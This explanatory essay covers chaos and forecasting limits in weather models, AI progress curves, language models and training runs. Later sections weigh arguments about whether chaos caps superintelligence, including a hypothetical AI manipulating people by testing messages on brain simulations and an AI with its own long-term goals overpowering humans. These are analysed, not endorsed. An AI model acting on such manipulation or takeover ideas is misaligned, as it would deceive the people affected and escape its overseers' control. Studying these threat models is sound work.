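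Pielke, Shen and Zeng argued in a letter printed in Physics Today's *Butterfly effects* that a butterfly in Brazil cannot cause a tornado in Texas, because friction between molecules destroys such a tiny disturbance. Valadão and colleagues later found that, in a simplified model of turbulence, a very small disturbance shrinks at first, sometimes by several orders of magnitude, but eventually grows. A butterfly could therefore affect the weather in principle, unless its effect first became too small to distinguish from the motion of molecules.

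Durran and Gingrich (2014) concluded from simulations of two winter storms that errors in the large-scale pattern may often limit forecasts of smaller weather systems, even without errors in the smallest eddies. This fits the finding that better starting data could still extend forecasts by several days.

### Why AI models miss the butterfly effect

An AI weather model is a neural network trained on about 40 years of past weather. It calculates the state of the atmosphere 6 to 24 hours ahead from the current state, and repeats that step to produce a longer forecast. According to *Missing the Butterfly and Predicting the Past* (Hassanzadeh, Li and colleagues, 2026), these models outperform the best physics-based ones on many common measures of accuracy, using a tiny fraction of the computing power. Leading forecasting centres are putting them into daily use, although the models do badly on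 extreme weather unlike anything in their training data.

A more accurate model does not necessarily predict the weather much further ahead. Forecasts from Pangu-Weather, which Huawei released in 2023, stay above the 0.6 standard for 9.3 days, about as long as the physics-based forecasts that Zhang and colleagues described.

In 2023 Tobias Selz and George Craig tested whether Pangu-Weather reproduces the real butterfly effect. As Palmer recounts, they compared pairs of forecasts whose starting states differed by a typical measurement error, then reduced the difference a thousandfold. The tiny differences grew very rapidly at first in a physics-based model, but not in Pangu-Weather. Selz and Craig later found the same flaw in AI models with quite different designs. Anyone who used such a model to measure the limit would wrongly conclude that better data could keep extending forecasts. The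 flaw makes little difference to everyday forecasts for now because, as Sidik explains in *AI meets its match*, the butterfly effect is still negligible compared with measurement errors.

Hassanzadeh and colleagues trace the problem to the training data, which leave out the small, fast motions that make errors grow quickly. They first trained 12 networks with the same design on a toy system in which 8 slow variables interact with 256 fast ones. Those trained only on the slow variables, at widely spaced times, forecast those variables well but showed no butterfly effect. Those trained on all the variables at every time step reproduced the rapid growth of errors, but their forecasts were about seven times worse.

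The team then ran the four published versions of Pangu-Weather, which move forward by 24, 6, 3 or 1 hours at a time. With shorter steps, small errors grew faster, and the useful range of the forecasts fell from 9.3 days for the 24-hour version to 2.0 days for the 1-hour version. Some of that loss may come from the number of steps, since the 1-hour version takes 24 times as many to reach the same date and can make a mistake at each one. But more steps alone probably do not explain the faster growth of small errors, because in the toy system, shortening the time step had little effect on that growth unless the training data also included the fast variables. Hassanzadeh and colleagues do not claim to have found the real butterfly effect in Pangu-Weather, because even its hourly data omit most small-scale motion.

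Another of their experiments supports the idea that AI models learn a smoother atmosphere than the real one. They trained a network to work backwards from today's weather to yesterday's, and its results stayed useful for 6.5 days into the past, compared with 9.1 days into the future for the matching forecast model. Running the physical equations backwards fails almost at once, because reversing friction makes small errors grow rapidly.

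If this explanation is right, AI models forecast well partly because they learn the average effect of small motions without the errors that those motions amplify. This doesn't remove the limit, because small disturbances in the real atmosphere keep growing whether or not a model includes them.

### Thirty days, with hindsight

Vonich and Hakim (2026), in *Atmospheric Predictability Beyond 30 Days with Machine Learning*, looked for starting states that would let GraphCast, an AI model from Google DeepMind, follow the real weather for much longer. After each run, they compared the forecast with the actual weather, calculated how each number in the starting state had contributed to the error, and adjusted those numbers slightly before running the model again. They repeated this hundreds of times.

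They did this for 732 starting times, two for every day of 2020. The average error at ten days fell by 86 percent, and every forecast improved by at least 77 percent. For 61 of the starting times, they fitted the forecasts to 32 days of weather instead of 14. Those forecasts stayed above the 0.6 standard for 27.5 days and kept some detectable skill for 33. The adjustments were no larger than typical errors in the starting data.

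Nobody could have issued these forecasts at the time, because finding the starting states required a record of the following weeks' weather. Chaos makes this kind of fitting easier. For instance, someone who already knew how the two runs of the logistic map ended could get close to either result by changing the fourth decimal place of the starting value.

However, GraphCast starts from two states of the atmosphere, six hours apart, and Vonich and Hakim had to match 128 later states by adjusting only those two. The average adjustment also made physical sense. It strengthened the Hadley circulation, in which air rises near the equator and sinks in the subtropics, and independent evidence suggests that this circulation is too weak in the weather record they started from.

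A more accurate starting state should help any good model, so Vonich and Hakim ran the same 732 starting states in Pangu-Weather. Its error fell by at most 21 percent, on day four, when GraphCast's fell by 62 percent. Pangu-Weather could use only part of the adjusted data, which may explain some of the difference. They accept that the rest of the difference suggests many adjustments were compensating for faults in GraphCast.

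In November 2026 they tested this directly in *Distinguishing Initial-Condition and Model Error Using Machine-Learning Weather Models*. They left the starting state unchanged and instead adjusted the model, separately for each of 36 starting dates. Tuning 1,536 numbers, equivalent to 0.004 percent of GraphCast's parameters, reduced the error at ten days by 71 percent. Tuning about 90,000 reduced it by 86 percent, about as much as adjusting the starting state had. A forecast that closely follows the later weather therefore doesn't show that its starting state was right.

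Vonich and Hakim then adjusted the model and the starting state together, but kept a change to the starting state only if it improved the forecasts of both GraphCast and Pangu-Weather. Without this restriction, the new starting states alone had reduced error over ten days by 79 percent in GraphCast and 14 percent in Pangu-Weather. With it, the reductions were 31 and 21 percent.

This is good evidence that some starting states improve forecasts in more than one model, although both models may share some faults. The 30-day figure is much less secure. Vonich and Hakim now say they are less certain that it shows a longer natural limit, because they cannot tell where real correction ends and overfitting begins. Overfitting means fitting a model to the accidents of one stretch of weather. Forecasters would also need to find better starting states without knowing the later weather. One simple shortcut,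 adding the average adjustment to every starting state, reduced errors by only 1 to 2 percent in the 2020 experiments.

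## What if the model is slightly wrong, and not only the starting data?

Vonich and Hakim could improve GraphCast's past forecasts about equally well by changing the starting state or the model. But the two kinds of error are very different when forecasting the future, because forecasters have a good way of handling errors in the starting data that can fail badly when the model is wrong.

Their solution is an ensemble, a set of forecasts like the 50 or so that weather centres run from slightly different starting states. If 15 of 50 runs bring rain on Thursday, forecasters put the chance of rain at 30 percent. In symbols, let P₀ be the probability distribution over possible starting states, and let φₜ be the rule that carries a state forward by a time t. Then

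P(state is in A at time t) = P₀(all x for which φₜ(x) is in A).

If φₜ is exactly right and P₀ describes the uncertainty properly, this probability is right too. Chaos makes the runs diverge, so the forecast becomes less precise but not misleading. But every run uses the same φₜ, so adding more runs doesn't correct a mistake in it.

Frigg, Bradley and colleagues (2014) argue in *Laplace's Demon and the Adventures of His Apprentices* that errors in the model limit prediction more seriously than errors in the starting data. Their concern is structural model error, a difference between a model's equations and how the system actually works. This is worse than not knowing the value of a constant, because a forecaster can run the model with different values, but no value will correct an equation that has the wrong form.

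### A pond of fish

Their example is a pond of fish that produce a new generation every week. Let r be the number of fish as a share of the most that the pond could hold. The forecaster uses the logistic map, so next week's value is L = 4r(1 − r). The fish actually follow a slightly different equation,

(1 − ε) · 4r(1 − r) + ε · (16/5)(r − 2r³ + r⁴), with ε = 0.1.

This simplifies to L − 0.02L(1 − L), so the two equations' predictions for the following week never differ by more than 0.005.

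Frigg and colleagues took 1,024 starting values close to the true one, ran them through both equations, and counted how many ended up in each of 32 equal intervals. After two and four weeks, the two sets of probabilities overlapped fairly well. After eight weeks they hardly overlapped, so the forecaster was confident of things that did not happen and thought the actual outcome very unlikely.

They then repeated this with 2,048 randomly chosen starting distributions. They used relative entropy, the sum of p ln(p/q) over the intervals, to compare the probabilities p from the forecaster's model with the true probabilities q. It is zero when the two agree, and in this experiment it could not exceed about 10.4. At eight weeks the forecaster was roughly right in only a quarter of the cases, and in almost half the relative entropy was 7 or more.

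Knowing the exact starting value would not have helped. From r = 0.2, the forecaster's equation gives 0.82 after four weeks and 0.40 after eight, while the true equation gives 0.79 and 0.93.

Even the four-week forecasts, which looked good, were costly to rely on. Frigg and colleagues imagined a forecaster who opens a casino, takes bets on the state of the pond four weeks later, and sets the odds from the model's probabilities. Nine gamblers started with £1,000 each and knew no more about fish than the casino did. Each repeatedly bet a tenth of their money on outcomes whose quoted probability fell within a fixed range, such as 1/16 to 1/8. After 2,500 rounds, seven had at least ten times their original money and two were broke. Of 2,048 such casinos that started with £1 million each, most failed within a few rounds and the last failed after 40.

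The casino stayed in business when it offered less generous odds, treating every outcome as at least 20 percent likely even if the model gave it a lower probability. The resulting numbers aren't probabilities, since they add up to more than one. Frigg and colleagues accept this because they think a forecaster who knows the model is wrong shouldn't believe its probabilities anyway.

A more conventional remedy is to average the forecasts of many models, giving more weight to the more plausible ones. Frigg and colleagues object that nobody can define the set of all possible models, that any choice of weights would be arbitrary, and that the models a forecaster actually uses may not include the true one. In *Predicting under Structural Uncertainty*, Bschir and Braunack-Mayer reply that Frigg and colleagues underrate statisticians' tools for handling uncertainty about models, but they accept that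 climate science faces serious limits of this kind.

### Does the example generalise?

Erica Thompson, a researcher who worked on models of Atlantic storms, had named this the hawkmoth effect, by analogy with the butterfly effect. Frigg and colleagues recognised that one pond doesn't show that the effect is common, so they turned to the mathematics of structural stability for a more general argument.

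Two systems f and g are topologically conjugate if a continuous and reversible relabelling of states, h, turns every path of one into a path of the other. In symbols, h(f(x)) = g(h(x)). A system is structurally stable if every sufficiently similar system is conjugate to it. In 1966 Stephen Smale proved that some systems are not structurally stable and cannot be approximated by systems that are. Frigg and colleagues concluded that forecasters who use a nonlinear model should have to show that it is structurally stable. They admitted that they had no rigorous proof that instability would ruin probability forecasts, and called this step a plausibility argument.

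The philosopher Eric Winsberg and several co-authors have disputed both parts of the case. In *Missing the Forest for the Fish*, Goodwin and Winsberg (2016) treat the case as an argument by analogy and look for differences between fish ponds and climate models that weaken it. One difference is that climate projections are about how long-run averages will change under different conditions, such as higher or lower emissions, and are not supposed to depend on today's weather. Nabergall, Navas and Winsberg (2017) repeat this point from earlier work in *An antidote for hawkmoths*.

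The pond example partly supports this. After 16 and 32 weeks, the two sets of probabilities were similar again because both were approaching the long-run frequencies of their equations, and those frequencies are similar. Frigg and colleagues warn against relying on this elsewhere. Similar equations can have different long-run frequencies, and a changing climate may not have fixed ones.

Nabergall and colleagues mainly criticise the argument from structural stability. When two systems are not conjugate, their behaviour differs in kind, but that does not determine how far apart their predictions will be or how soon. A small mistake in a structurally unstable model therefore may or may not cause a large error. *An Antidote for Hawkmoths* also objects that the logistic map is not a candidate for structural stability, and that the largest error in a single step is a poor measure of how close two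 models are.

A short calculation supports the first of those objections. The two pond equations are conjugate, and the relabelling takes 0.2 to about 0.2019. If the true equation starts from 0.2019, it stays within 0.01 of the forecaster's path from 0.2 for all eight weeks. The forecaster's mistake about the equation therefore has the same effect as a mistake of about 0.002 in the starting value, which chaos then amplifies. A wider spread of starting values would have covered this mistake but would have made the forecast vaguer. The pond example shows that a small model error can make an ensemble badly overconfident, but structural instability is not the reason.

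Frigg and colleagues could answer that forecasters don't know how much wider to make the spread, and that in other systems there may be no starting value that is good enough. They cite Kevin Judd and Leonard Smith's argument that, under very general assumptions, no path of an imperfect model stays consistent with the observations.

In *An ineffective antidote for hawkmoths*, Frigg and Smith (2022) rejected the criticisms and restated their position. They maintain that if a model's dynamics are structurally unstable, structural error limits, in principle, the model's ability to produce probabilities good enough for making decisions. This is narrower than the 2014 paper's central claim that the slightest structural error compromises such forecasts in any nonlinear model. The narrower claim is easier to defend, but it is still open to the objection that instability alone doesn't determine the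 size of the errors.

### Which conclusions survive a change of model?

Mayo-Wilson (2015), in *Structural Chaos*, made the analogy with chaos precise without using structural stability. He measured the distance between two models by the largest difference between their predictions one step ahead. He called a set of models structurally chaotic around a given model if, for any starting state and any region, the set contains models arbitrarily close to the given one that lead from that state to that region after enough steps. He proved that a set is structurally chaotic around the true model whenever the true system is chaotic and the set includes every model that the available data cannot distinguish from the true one.

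That enormous set includes models that agree with the truth everywhere except at a few isolated points, where they make a tiny jump. Few scientists would take such models seriously. Mayo-Wilson recognised that his result is a version of the problem of induction, since many rules fit the past but predict different futures. He also doubted that structural stability is the right counterpart to chaos, partly because most definitions of stability concern only one step, whereas chaos is about the distant future.

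Dethier (2021), in *Climate Models and the Irrelevance of Chaos*, thinks both sides have been arguing about the wrong thing. Members of Frigg's group had compared forecasting with a structurally wrong model to predicting Mercury's path with Newton's physics, which Einstein's theory later corrected. Dethier points out that after a hundred years, the Newtonian prediction is off by only about a fortieth of the Moon's apparent width. Whether a structural error matters depends on the time span and the precision the user needs.

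He proposes asking instead whether a conclusion is safe, meaning that it would still have about as much support if its assumptions were replaced with others that the evidence also makes fairly likely. He borrows a non-chaotic example from the philosopher George Smith. Johannes Kepler found that planets move in ellipses with the Sun at one focus, which implies that gravity weakens with the square of the distance. If the Sun were at the centre of the ellipse, the force would grow in proportion to the distance. For a nearly circular orbit, seventeenth-century astronomers could hardly tell the two arrangements apart. The inverse-square law is correct, but deriving it from the shape of the orbits alone was unsafe, whereas it would have been safe to conclude only that the force depends in some way on distance.

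Lam (2021), in *Climate modelling and structural stability*, observes that both sides accept that structural error is a worry in some cases and disagree mainly about how many. Frigg and colleagues are right that an ensemble built from one model covers only uncertainty about the starting data, and that its forecasts can be precise and wrong with no sign of the error. But Winsberg and his co-authors correctly point out that no theorem shows that this undermines nonlinear models in general. Lam explains that Smale's result doesn't show that most systems are unstable, let alone most climate models. Each forecast therefore needs its own check, and Dethier's test seems the most useful one because it applies to any model, chaotic or not.

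### Two curves for AI progress

METR, a non-profit that tests AI models, publishes a measure of progress that many forecasters extrapolate. It gives models tasks, mostly in software, and estimates how long each one takes a skilled person. A model's time horizon is how long a skilled person needs for tasks that the model completes half the time. In November 2026, METR reported in *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly...* that public models had horizons of up to 27 hours, compared with about an hour in March 2025. The horizon was doubling about every 3.6 months.

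The simplest extrapolation assumes that the doubling time stays the same. After t months the horizon is then

H(t) = 27 × 2^(t/3.6) hours,

which after 36 months, or ten doublings, comes to about 27,600 hours. That is nearly 14 years of full-time work.

Now suppose instead that each doubling takes 10 percent less time than the one before. The first takes 3.6 months, the second 3.24, the third 2.92, and so on. Infinitely many doublings then fit into a finite time,

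3.6 × (1 + 0.9 + 0.9² + …) = 3.6 / (1 − 0.9) = 36 months,

and the horizon becomes infinite. This would mean that a model succeeded at least half the time on tasks of the kind METR measures, however long they took people. It would not mean infinite intelligence.

| Months after November 2026 | Steady doubling | Each doubling 10 percent quicker |
|---|---|---|
| 6 | 86 hours | 90 hours |
| 12 | 270 hours | 390 hours |
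| 24 | 2,700 hours | 37,000 hours |
| 30 | 8,700 hours | 3.6 million hours |
| 36 | 27,600 hours | infinite |

These calculations illustrate how much depends on the choice of model and are not forecasts. Both curves start from the same horizon and doubling time. The first reaches 167 hours, about a month of full-time work, after 9.5 months, and the second after 8.7 months. For the first six months, the gap between them is at most a few hours, much too small for METR's tests to detect.

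Past data don't show which curve is right either. Traced back from 27 hours, the steady curve reaches one hour about 17 months earlier, and the accelerating curve about 23 months earlier. The actual gap was 20 months, midway between the two. The comparison is also rough, because METR has changed its tasks since then.

An error in the starting data would matter much less. If METR's figure were twice the true value, the steady curve would reach each later value 3.6 months late. The accelerating curve would still become infinite after 36 months, because that date depends only on the first doubling time and how quickly the doubling times shrink. Neither curve is chaotic, and they disagree only because their equations differ.

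By Dethier's test, the prediction of a 167-hour horizon within a year is fairly safe, whichever of these curves is right. Even with a modest slowdown, in which each doubling took 10 percent longer than the last, the horizon would reach 167 hours in just over ten months. The prediction would fail if progress suddenly halted, which none of these curves allows for. The prediction of an infinite horizon within three years is unsafe, and so is the reassuring prediction that the horizon will still be only 14 working years by then, because it relies just as heavily on the assumption that the doubling time will stay the same.

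### The AI 2027 dispute

Forecasters had already argued over these two curves in 2025. That April, the AI Futures Project, a forecasting group, published *AI 2027*, a scenario in which AI systems become better than the best human programmers in 2027 and then rapidly speed up AI research. To support the date, it also published a timeline model by Eli Lifland, Nikola Jurkovic and others. One version of the model extrapolated METR's time horizon and gave substantial weight to a curve on which each doubling takes 10 percent less time than the last.

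In June 2025 the blogger titotal published *A deep critique of AI 2027's bad timeline models*. Its central complaint was about that curve, which goes to infinity within a few years almost regardless of the starting horizon, so the measurements hardly affect the forecast. Titotal also argued that the curve fitted METR's past results poorly, and that the forecast included too little justification for choosing it when other curves would have led to very different dates.

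Lifland replied for himself and Daniel Kokotajlo, who leads the AI Futures Project. He agreed that titotal had found some mistakes and poor explanations, and they paid titotal $500 in thanks. But he did not think the criticisms overturned their main conclusion, that programmers of this kind were a serious possibility by 2027. He also defended the accelerating curve, arguing that an AI that can do tasks of any length has an infinite horizon, which steady doubling never reaches, so growth must become faster than exponential at some point if such an AI is to exist.

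That argument is sound, but it doesn't establish when the speedup begins or how strong it is. If each doubling took only 1 percent less time than the last, the same calculation from November 2026 would give 30 years instead of three. Titotal was right that the date came largely from an assumption, but that doesn't show the date was too early, because steady doubling is also an assumption.

In December 2025 the AI Futures Project released a new model that represents AI research in more detail, including how much AI systems speed up that research before they can do all the programming themselves. Its forecast for the full automation of coding was about three years later than the old model's. The group attributed most of the change to a lower estimate of that early speed-up.

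## What does chaos imply for AI systems and their powers?

AI systems might be chaotic, even though the two curves for AI progress are not. If they are, tiny differences could determine what a model writes or learns to do. Chaos in the outside world could also limit how far ahead an AI system can predict, however intelligent it is, and some researchers have concluded that this limits its power too.

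### Rounding errors in language models

A language model turns its input text into lists of numbers, passes them through a fixed series of layers, and produces a score for every token (a word or part of a word) that could come next. The computer rounds as it calculates, so the order in which it adds numbers can change the total. If it keeps three significant figures, (1,000 + 4) + 4 comes to 1,000, but 1,000 + (4 + 4) comes to 1,010. Graphics chips don't always add numbers in the same order, so the same model can produce slightly different scores for the same text.

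Islam, Villarreal and colleagues (2026), in *Numerical Instability and Chaos*, studied what happens to such errors in Meta's Llama-3.1-8B and OpenAI's GPT-OSS-20B. They shifted the numbers x that represent the input by a small distance ε in a direction v, and measured how far the model's final internal state f moved for each unit of shift:

D(ε, v) = ‖f(x + εv) − f(x)‖ / ε.

Rounding erased the smallest shifts, so the result did not change. Shifts above a threshold (about 10⁻¹⁰ in one Llama example) survived and set off a cascade of rounding errors in the early layers. These errors grew by about the same amount whatever the direction of the shift. Much larger shifts, such as 0.1, outweighed the rounding errors, and the model responded to the real difference in its input.

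The avalanches produced values of D in the millions, but mainly because ε was so small. The final state typically moved by only 0.0001 to 0.015. Such small shifts matter most when two tokens are almost tied. The team took the prompt "The capital of France is", adjusted the numbers representing it until two tokens had nearly equal scores, and then tested a fine grid of further changes no larger than 10⁻⁸. The top token differed between neighbouring grid points about 16 percent of the time. On ordinary prompts, the top token had a clear lead on average, and tiny changes hardly reduced it.

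This is not chaos in the strict sense, though Islam and colleagues call it that, because a Lyapunov exponent is an average over unlimited time and a model has a fixed number of layers. In the same Llama example, exact arithmetic would have amplified a small shift by a factor of at most 615. The measured factor was above 900, but it fell to about 600 when the team averaged 100 runs with a little random noise added.

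Writing a long answer is closer to a chaotic process, because the model adds each token to its input before choosing the next, so one changed token can alter everything after it. The experiments covered only a single step and don't show how quickly two answers would diverge. They give reason to doubt predictions of an output's exact wording, but little reason to doubt predictions of a model's average score over thousands of questions, since rounding errors shouldn't systematically favour right or wrong answers. The team also suggests that rounding explains why 23 to 31 percent of tasks go wrong in some systems of cooperating models, but did not test any such system.

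### The same training, different abilities

Chance also affects what a model learns. Before training, a developer picks a random seed, a number that determines the network's starting parameters and the order of its training data. Zhao, Qin and colleagues (2025), in *Random Scaling of Emergent Capabilities*, trained large groups of networks that differed only in their seeds. In one experiment, they trained 200 small networks of each size to add numbers of up to 35 digits, then tested them on 40-digit numbers. At many sizes the networks split into two clusters, one that did well on the longer numbers and one that mostly failed.

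In another experiment, researchers trained networks to turn statements such as "My unicorn does move" into questions. The training examples fitted both the correct rule, which depends on sentence structure, and a wrong one that depends on word order. Of 80 six-layer networks, most scored 100 percent on sentences where the two rules give different answers, but some scored zero.

Training many large models from scratch would cost too much, so the team made 80 copies of Qwen2.5-0.5B, a language model with half a billion parameters, and replaced the values in each copy's last layer with random ones. They then retrained each copy on news articles mixed with multiple-choice questions. When questions made up 10 percent of the mixture, some copies scored close to zero because they never learned the answer format, while others scored at least 25 percent, about what guessing would achieve. The split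 remained when the team used a continuous score instead of marking answers right or wrong. But the copies' training loss, the usual measure of how well a model predicts text, formed a single smooth cluster.

The timing of new abilities also varies. *Emergent Capabilities Arise Randomly from Learning Sparse Attention Patterns* (2026) examined Pythia language models of five sizes, with ten random seeds for each size. Abilities appeared abruptly and at random points in training, when a model learned which parts of its input to attend to for a task.

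None of this establishes chaos, because a new seed changes many starting values at once and by large amounts. To test for chaos, researchers would have to start two runs almost identically and measure how fast they diverged. The results look more like multistability, with each cluster of runs corresponding to one of the possible patterns.

The unpredictability therefore concerns individual runs. If half of all runs acquire an ability, a sample of 80 will usually give that rate to within 11 percentage points, but it won't show whether the next run will acquire the ability. A developer that can afford only one run of its largest model can't rely on an average. For any particular ability, the problem may ease as models get larger, since a Qwen model three times larger learned the answer format in every run.

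### A fractal border

Some training runs fail completely. At each step, the computer changes the parameters W by an amount that depends on a setting called the learning rate, η:

W ← W − η g(W),

where g(W) is the gradient, the direction in which the model's error rises fastest. If η is too large, the steps overshoot and the error grows instead of shrinking.

Sohl-Dickstein (2024), in *The boundary of neural network trainability is fractal*, noticed that training a neural network resembles generating the Mandelbrot set, a famous fractal. The set is generated by repeating the rule z ← z² + c and recording which values of c let z grow without limit. He repeatedly trained a tiny network with 272 parameters, usually for 500 steps, varying the learning rates of its two layers and recording which combinations succeeded. He then doubled the magnification of the border between success and failure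 about 50 times. In all six versions of the experiment, new detail kept appearing over a more than ten-billion-fold range of scales.

*Mapping the Edge of Chaos* (2025), which reports similar borders for transformers, the type of network behind most language models, gives the fractal dimensions that Sohl-Dickstein measured as 1.17 to 1.98. A smooth curve has dimension 1 and a filled area has dimension 2. A standard formula converts the dimension d into a limit on prediction. If someone knows two settings only to within ε, the share of cases in which they can't tell which side of the border they are on is roughly proportional to

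ε^(2−d).

If the border is smooth, making the settings ten times more precise reduces the number of doubtful cases to a tenth. If d = 1.55, which he found in one version, more than a third of the doubtful cases remain. If d = 1.98, about 95 percent remain.

This finding is the closest of these to chaos, because a fixed rule is repeated many times and the result is extremely sensitive to tiny changes. But most of the changes were to the settings, not to the starting state, and the sensitivity occurred only at the border. Parts of the border aren't fractal. Anyone can predict whether a run will succeed or fail when its settings are far from the border.

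Developers can't simply avoid settings near the point where training fails, because the best settings are often close to it. But they can monitor a training run and restart from an earlier point with a lower learning rate if the error begins to climb, so they don't have to know in advance whether the original settings will fail.

### The case for a ceiling

Heninger and Johnson (2023), in *Superintelligence Is Not Omniscience*, considered an AI system whose intelligence and computing power are limited only by the laws of physics. Its measurements would still contain small errors, and chaos would amplify them, making it harder for the system to predict the results of its actions and plan accordingly. They concluded that in chaotic systems, extra intelligence brings diminishing returns and even a superintelligence soon reaches a ceiling.

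AI Impacts' companion page, *AI Safety Arguments Affected by Chaos* (2023), compares three games. Most people can learn to play noughts and crosses perfectly, so a superintelligence could do no better. Chess can be played much better than humans play it. AI Impacts argues that nobody can plan beyond a few bounces in pinball.

*Limits of the Technological Singularity* (2020) had already quantified a similar argument, using the rule x ← x² − 1.9. With a starting error of 10⁻¹⁰, forecasts lasted 49 steps. Making the error a million times smaller extended them to only 74 steps. The paper concluded that machines with vastly more computing power might be only slightly better than people at predicting and planning, though it accepted that a slight advantage can be very valuable. For example, a trader who sees five seconds further ahead than everyone else can dominate a market.

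These arguments show that a ceiling exists in some tasks, but not that people are close to it. Sotala makes this point in *How Feasible Is the Rapid Development of Artificial Superintelligence?* and thinks AI could still improve substantially on human intelligence. Weather forecasters may well be near their limit, but in most other fields nobody has estimated how close people are to theirs.

A superintelligence might try to manipulate someone by testing thousands of messages on a simulation of their brain and sending the one that worked best. Heninger and Johnson also argued that no simulation could keep following a particular brain for longer than about a second, because errors in neurons can double in well under a second. People might therefore be harder to manipulate than some researchers fear. Heninger and Johnson admitted that they had not yet checked this against the obvious evidence,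 such as how well brainwashing works.

They thought chaos might also make it much harder to build an AI by simulating a brain. A simulation has to leave out detail below some scale, for example by describing each neuron with a few variables. That works only if the finer detail averages out. If it doesn't, the simulation has to include individual proteins, or even atoms. Researchers have known since 1986 how the 302 neurons of the worm *C. elegans* connect, but as of 2023 they had not produced a simulation that behaved like the worm. The page attributes this partly to a lack of funding.

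Both conclusions depend on how exact the simulation has to be. A simulated person may say something different from the original after a second but still react as that person usually would, which might be all a manipulator needs. AI Impacts accepts that simulations might capture typical behaviour, but warns that this behaviour could itself change unpredictably. The language models in METR's tests don't simulate a brain, so obstacles to brain simulation are weak evidence about how capable AI can become.

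### Long-term goals

Barak and Edelman, in *AI will change the world, but won’t take it over*, made a related argument about power in business and politics. They expect AI to become much better than people at short-term work that someone can judge once it is finished, such as writing software or designing a bridge. Its advantage would be much smaller in strategies that take years to show results, they argue, because the world is too unpredictable for brilliant long-range plans. They use "chaotic" loosely, without claiming that companies or countries meet the formal definition.

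They imagine two competing firms, one with a human chief executive who has AI engineers and advisers, and one made up entirely of AI. They doubt the all-AI firm would have much advantage. By the same reasoning, an AI system with its own long-term goals would not necessarily overpower people who had short-term AI on their side.

Their evidence includes cognitive test scores from the Swedish army's entrance examinations. Doctors scored about 1.2 standard deviations above average. Chief executives of companies with at least 250 employees scored only 0.85 above it, although they earned three times as much. Barak and Edelman argue that if quick information processing were the key to leadership, leaders would come from the top 0.1 percent.

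AI Impacts replies that executives may also need other qualities, such as charisma, and that companies might accept a somewhat lower score to get them. But in the same Swedish data, chief executives of firms with 10 to 24 employees scored 0.4 above average, less than half as far above it as those who ran the largest firms. This fits poorly with the idea that intelligence matters less when decisions involve more people. Differences between Swedish men are also weak evidence about a system far outside the human range.

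AI Impacts adds that chaos lowers the benefit of extra intelligence without making good rules of thumb easy to find. It expects the gap between humans and a superintelligence to be smaller than many people think, but not close to zero.

The AI chief executive in the essay follows an elaborate strategy that nobody can check along the way and that works only if the firm sticks with it. Unpredictability is an excellent reason to distrust such a strategy. But a firm can also pursue a ten-year goal by deciding what to do each week based on the results so far. Those weekly decisions are short-term work, at which Barak and Edelman expect AI to excel. They can answer that the human-led firm would have equally good AI advisers. The contest might then depend on how much time the human-led firm loses while people read and approve the advice, which chaos doesn't determine.

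### Why good players don't need to predict

Heninger (2023) wrote in *You Can't Predict a Game of Pinball* that nobody can plan a consistently good strategy without predicting what will happen. Yet he also described how professionals play consistently well. They catch the ball with a flipper, then aim for a ramp that scores points and returns the ball to the flippers. They avoid the parts of the board where the motion is chaotic.

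Critics pointed out that although the ball's path between the disks is unpredictable, as the calculation of 12 bounces shows, this puts no obvious ceiling on a player's score. Predicting a system and controlling it are different tasks. Someone balancing a broom on their palm can't predict which way it will be leaning in a minute, but they can watch it tilt and move their hand to match, which requires predicting its motion only a fraction of a second ahead.

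Control engineers have worked out how much information this kind of feedback requires. Suppose a controller is trying to hold a quantity x near zero, but any error grows by a factor of a at every step, where a is greater than 1:

xₖ₊₁ = a xₖ + uₖ.

Here uₖ is the controller's correction. If the controller knows x to within an interval of width w, one step stretches the interval to aw. A correction moves the whole interval but doesn't make it any narrower, so only a new measurement can reduce the uncertainty. A measurement that supplies R bits can pick out one of 2ᴿ equal parts of the interval, which leaves a width of

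w′ = aw / 2ᴿ.

The uncertainty shrinks only if 2ᴿ is greater than a, or in other words if

R > log₂ a.

Under the data-rate theorem, a controller can stabilise an unstable linear system only if information about the system's state arrives faster than uncertainty about it grows. When the system is unstable in several directions, the minimum rate is the sum of the logarithms of the growth factors in those directions. Braslavsky, Middleton and Freudenberg (2003), in *Feedback Stabilization over SNR Constrained Channels*, credit this result to Nair and Evans.

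The error in pinball grows fivefold with each bounce, and log₂ 5 is about 2.3, so a controller needs at least 2.3 bits of information per bounce to keep the error from growing. Suppose it starts knowing the ball's position to within a millimetre. With 2 bits per bounce, the uncertainty grows by a quarter each time and exceeds the 2 cm radius of a disk after 14 bounces. With 3 bits, it shrinks to five-eighths each time and is below a hundredth of a millimetre after ten. If bumps in the board add as much as 0.3 mm of uncertainty per bounce, 3 bits still keep it at 0.1 mm after each measurement, for as long as the game lasts.

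A passive forecaster needs the same amount of information per bounce, but has to collect it all before the game begins. For 100 bounces that comes to about 232 bits, which is why the starting measurement would have to be impossibly precise. The controller can collect its 2.3 bits after each bounce, once chaos has magnified the error enough for an ordinary camera to detect.

Strictly, the theorem applies only to linear systems. Pinball is nonlinear, but small errors around a chosen path behave almost linearly. *Invariance Properties of Controlled Stochastic Nonlinear Systems under Information Constraints* (2019) notes that the same formula gives the minimum rate for holding a nonlinear system at an equilibrium, but that bringing the system under control from any starting state is a fundamentally different problem. The 2.3 bits are also a minimum because glancing bounces amplify errors more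 than fivefold.

Real communication links are also unreliable. *Data Rate Theorem for Stabilization Over Time-Varying Feedback Channels* (Minero, Franceschetti and colleagues, 2009) extends the theorem to links whose capacity varies and to disturbances of any size. A good average rate may not be enough, because a noisy link can perform badly for a long time and build up a backlog of uncertainty that the controller cannot clear (*The necessity and sufficiency of anytime capacity for stabilization*).

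### Access, speed and force

A controller must also be able to keep acting on what it learns. If it loses contact with the pinball for five bounces, the error grows 3,125-fold. Corrections that arrive one bounce late have to be five times as large.

Corrections must also be large enough. Suppose the controller can shift the ball by at most U per bounce. An error of x then becomes at least 5x − U after one bounce, so it can shrink only if x is less than U/4. With nudges of up to 1 mm, the controller can cancel an error of 0.2 mm completely. An error of 0.3 mm grows to 0.5 mm, then 1.5 mm, then 6.5 mm, even if the controller has the ball's exact position and applies the full 1 mm nudge each time.

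AI Impacts mentions cloud seeding as a way to partly control the weather, but points out that steering the weather would require adjusting one's actions every day. It would also require enough force to steer a storm, which better forecasts don't provide.

Brains are harder still to control in detail. If errors grow as fast as they do during a seizure, a controller would need at least two or three bits of information per second for each unstable direction. AI Impacts argues that if chaos amplifies atomic-scale noise until it affects behaviour, precise control would require atomic-scale inputs inside the brain.

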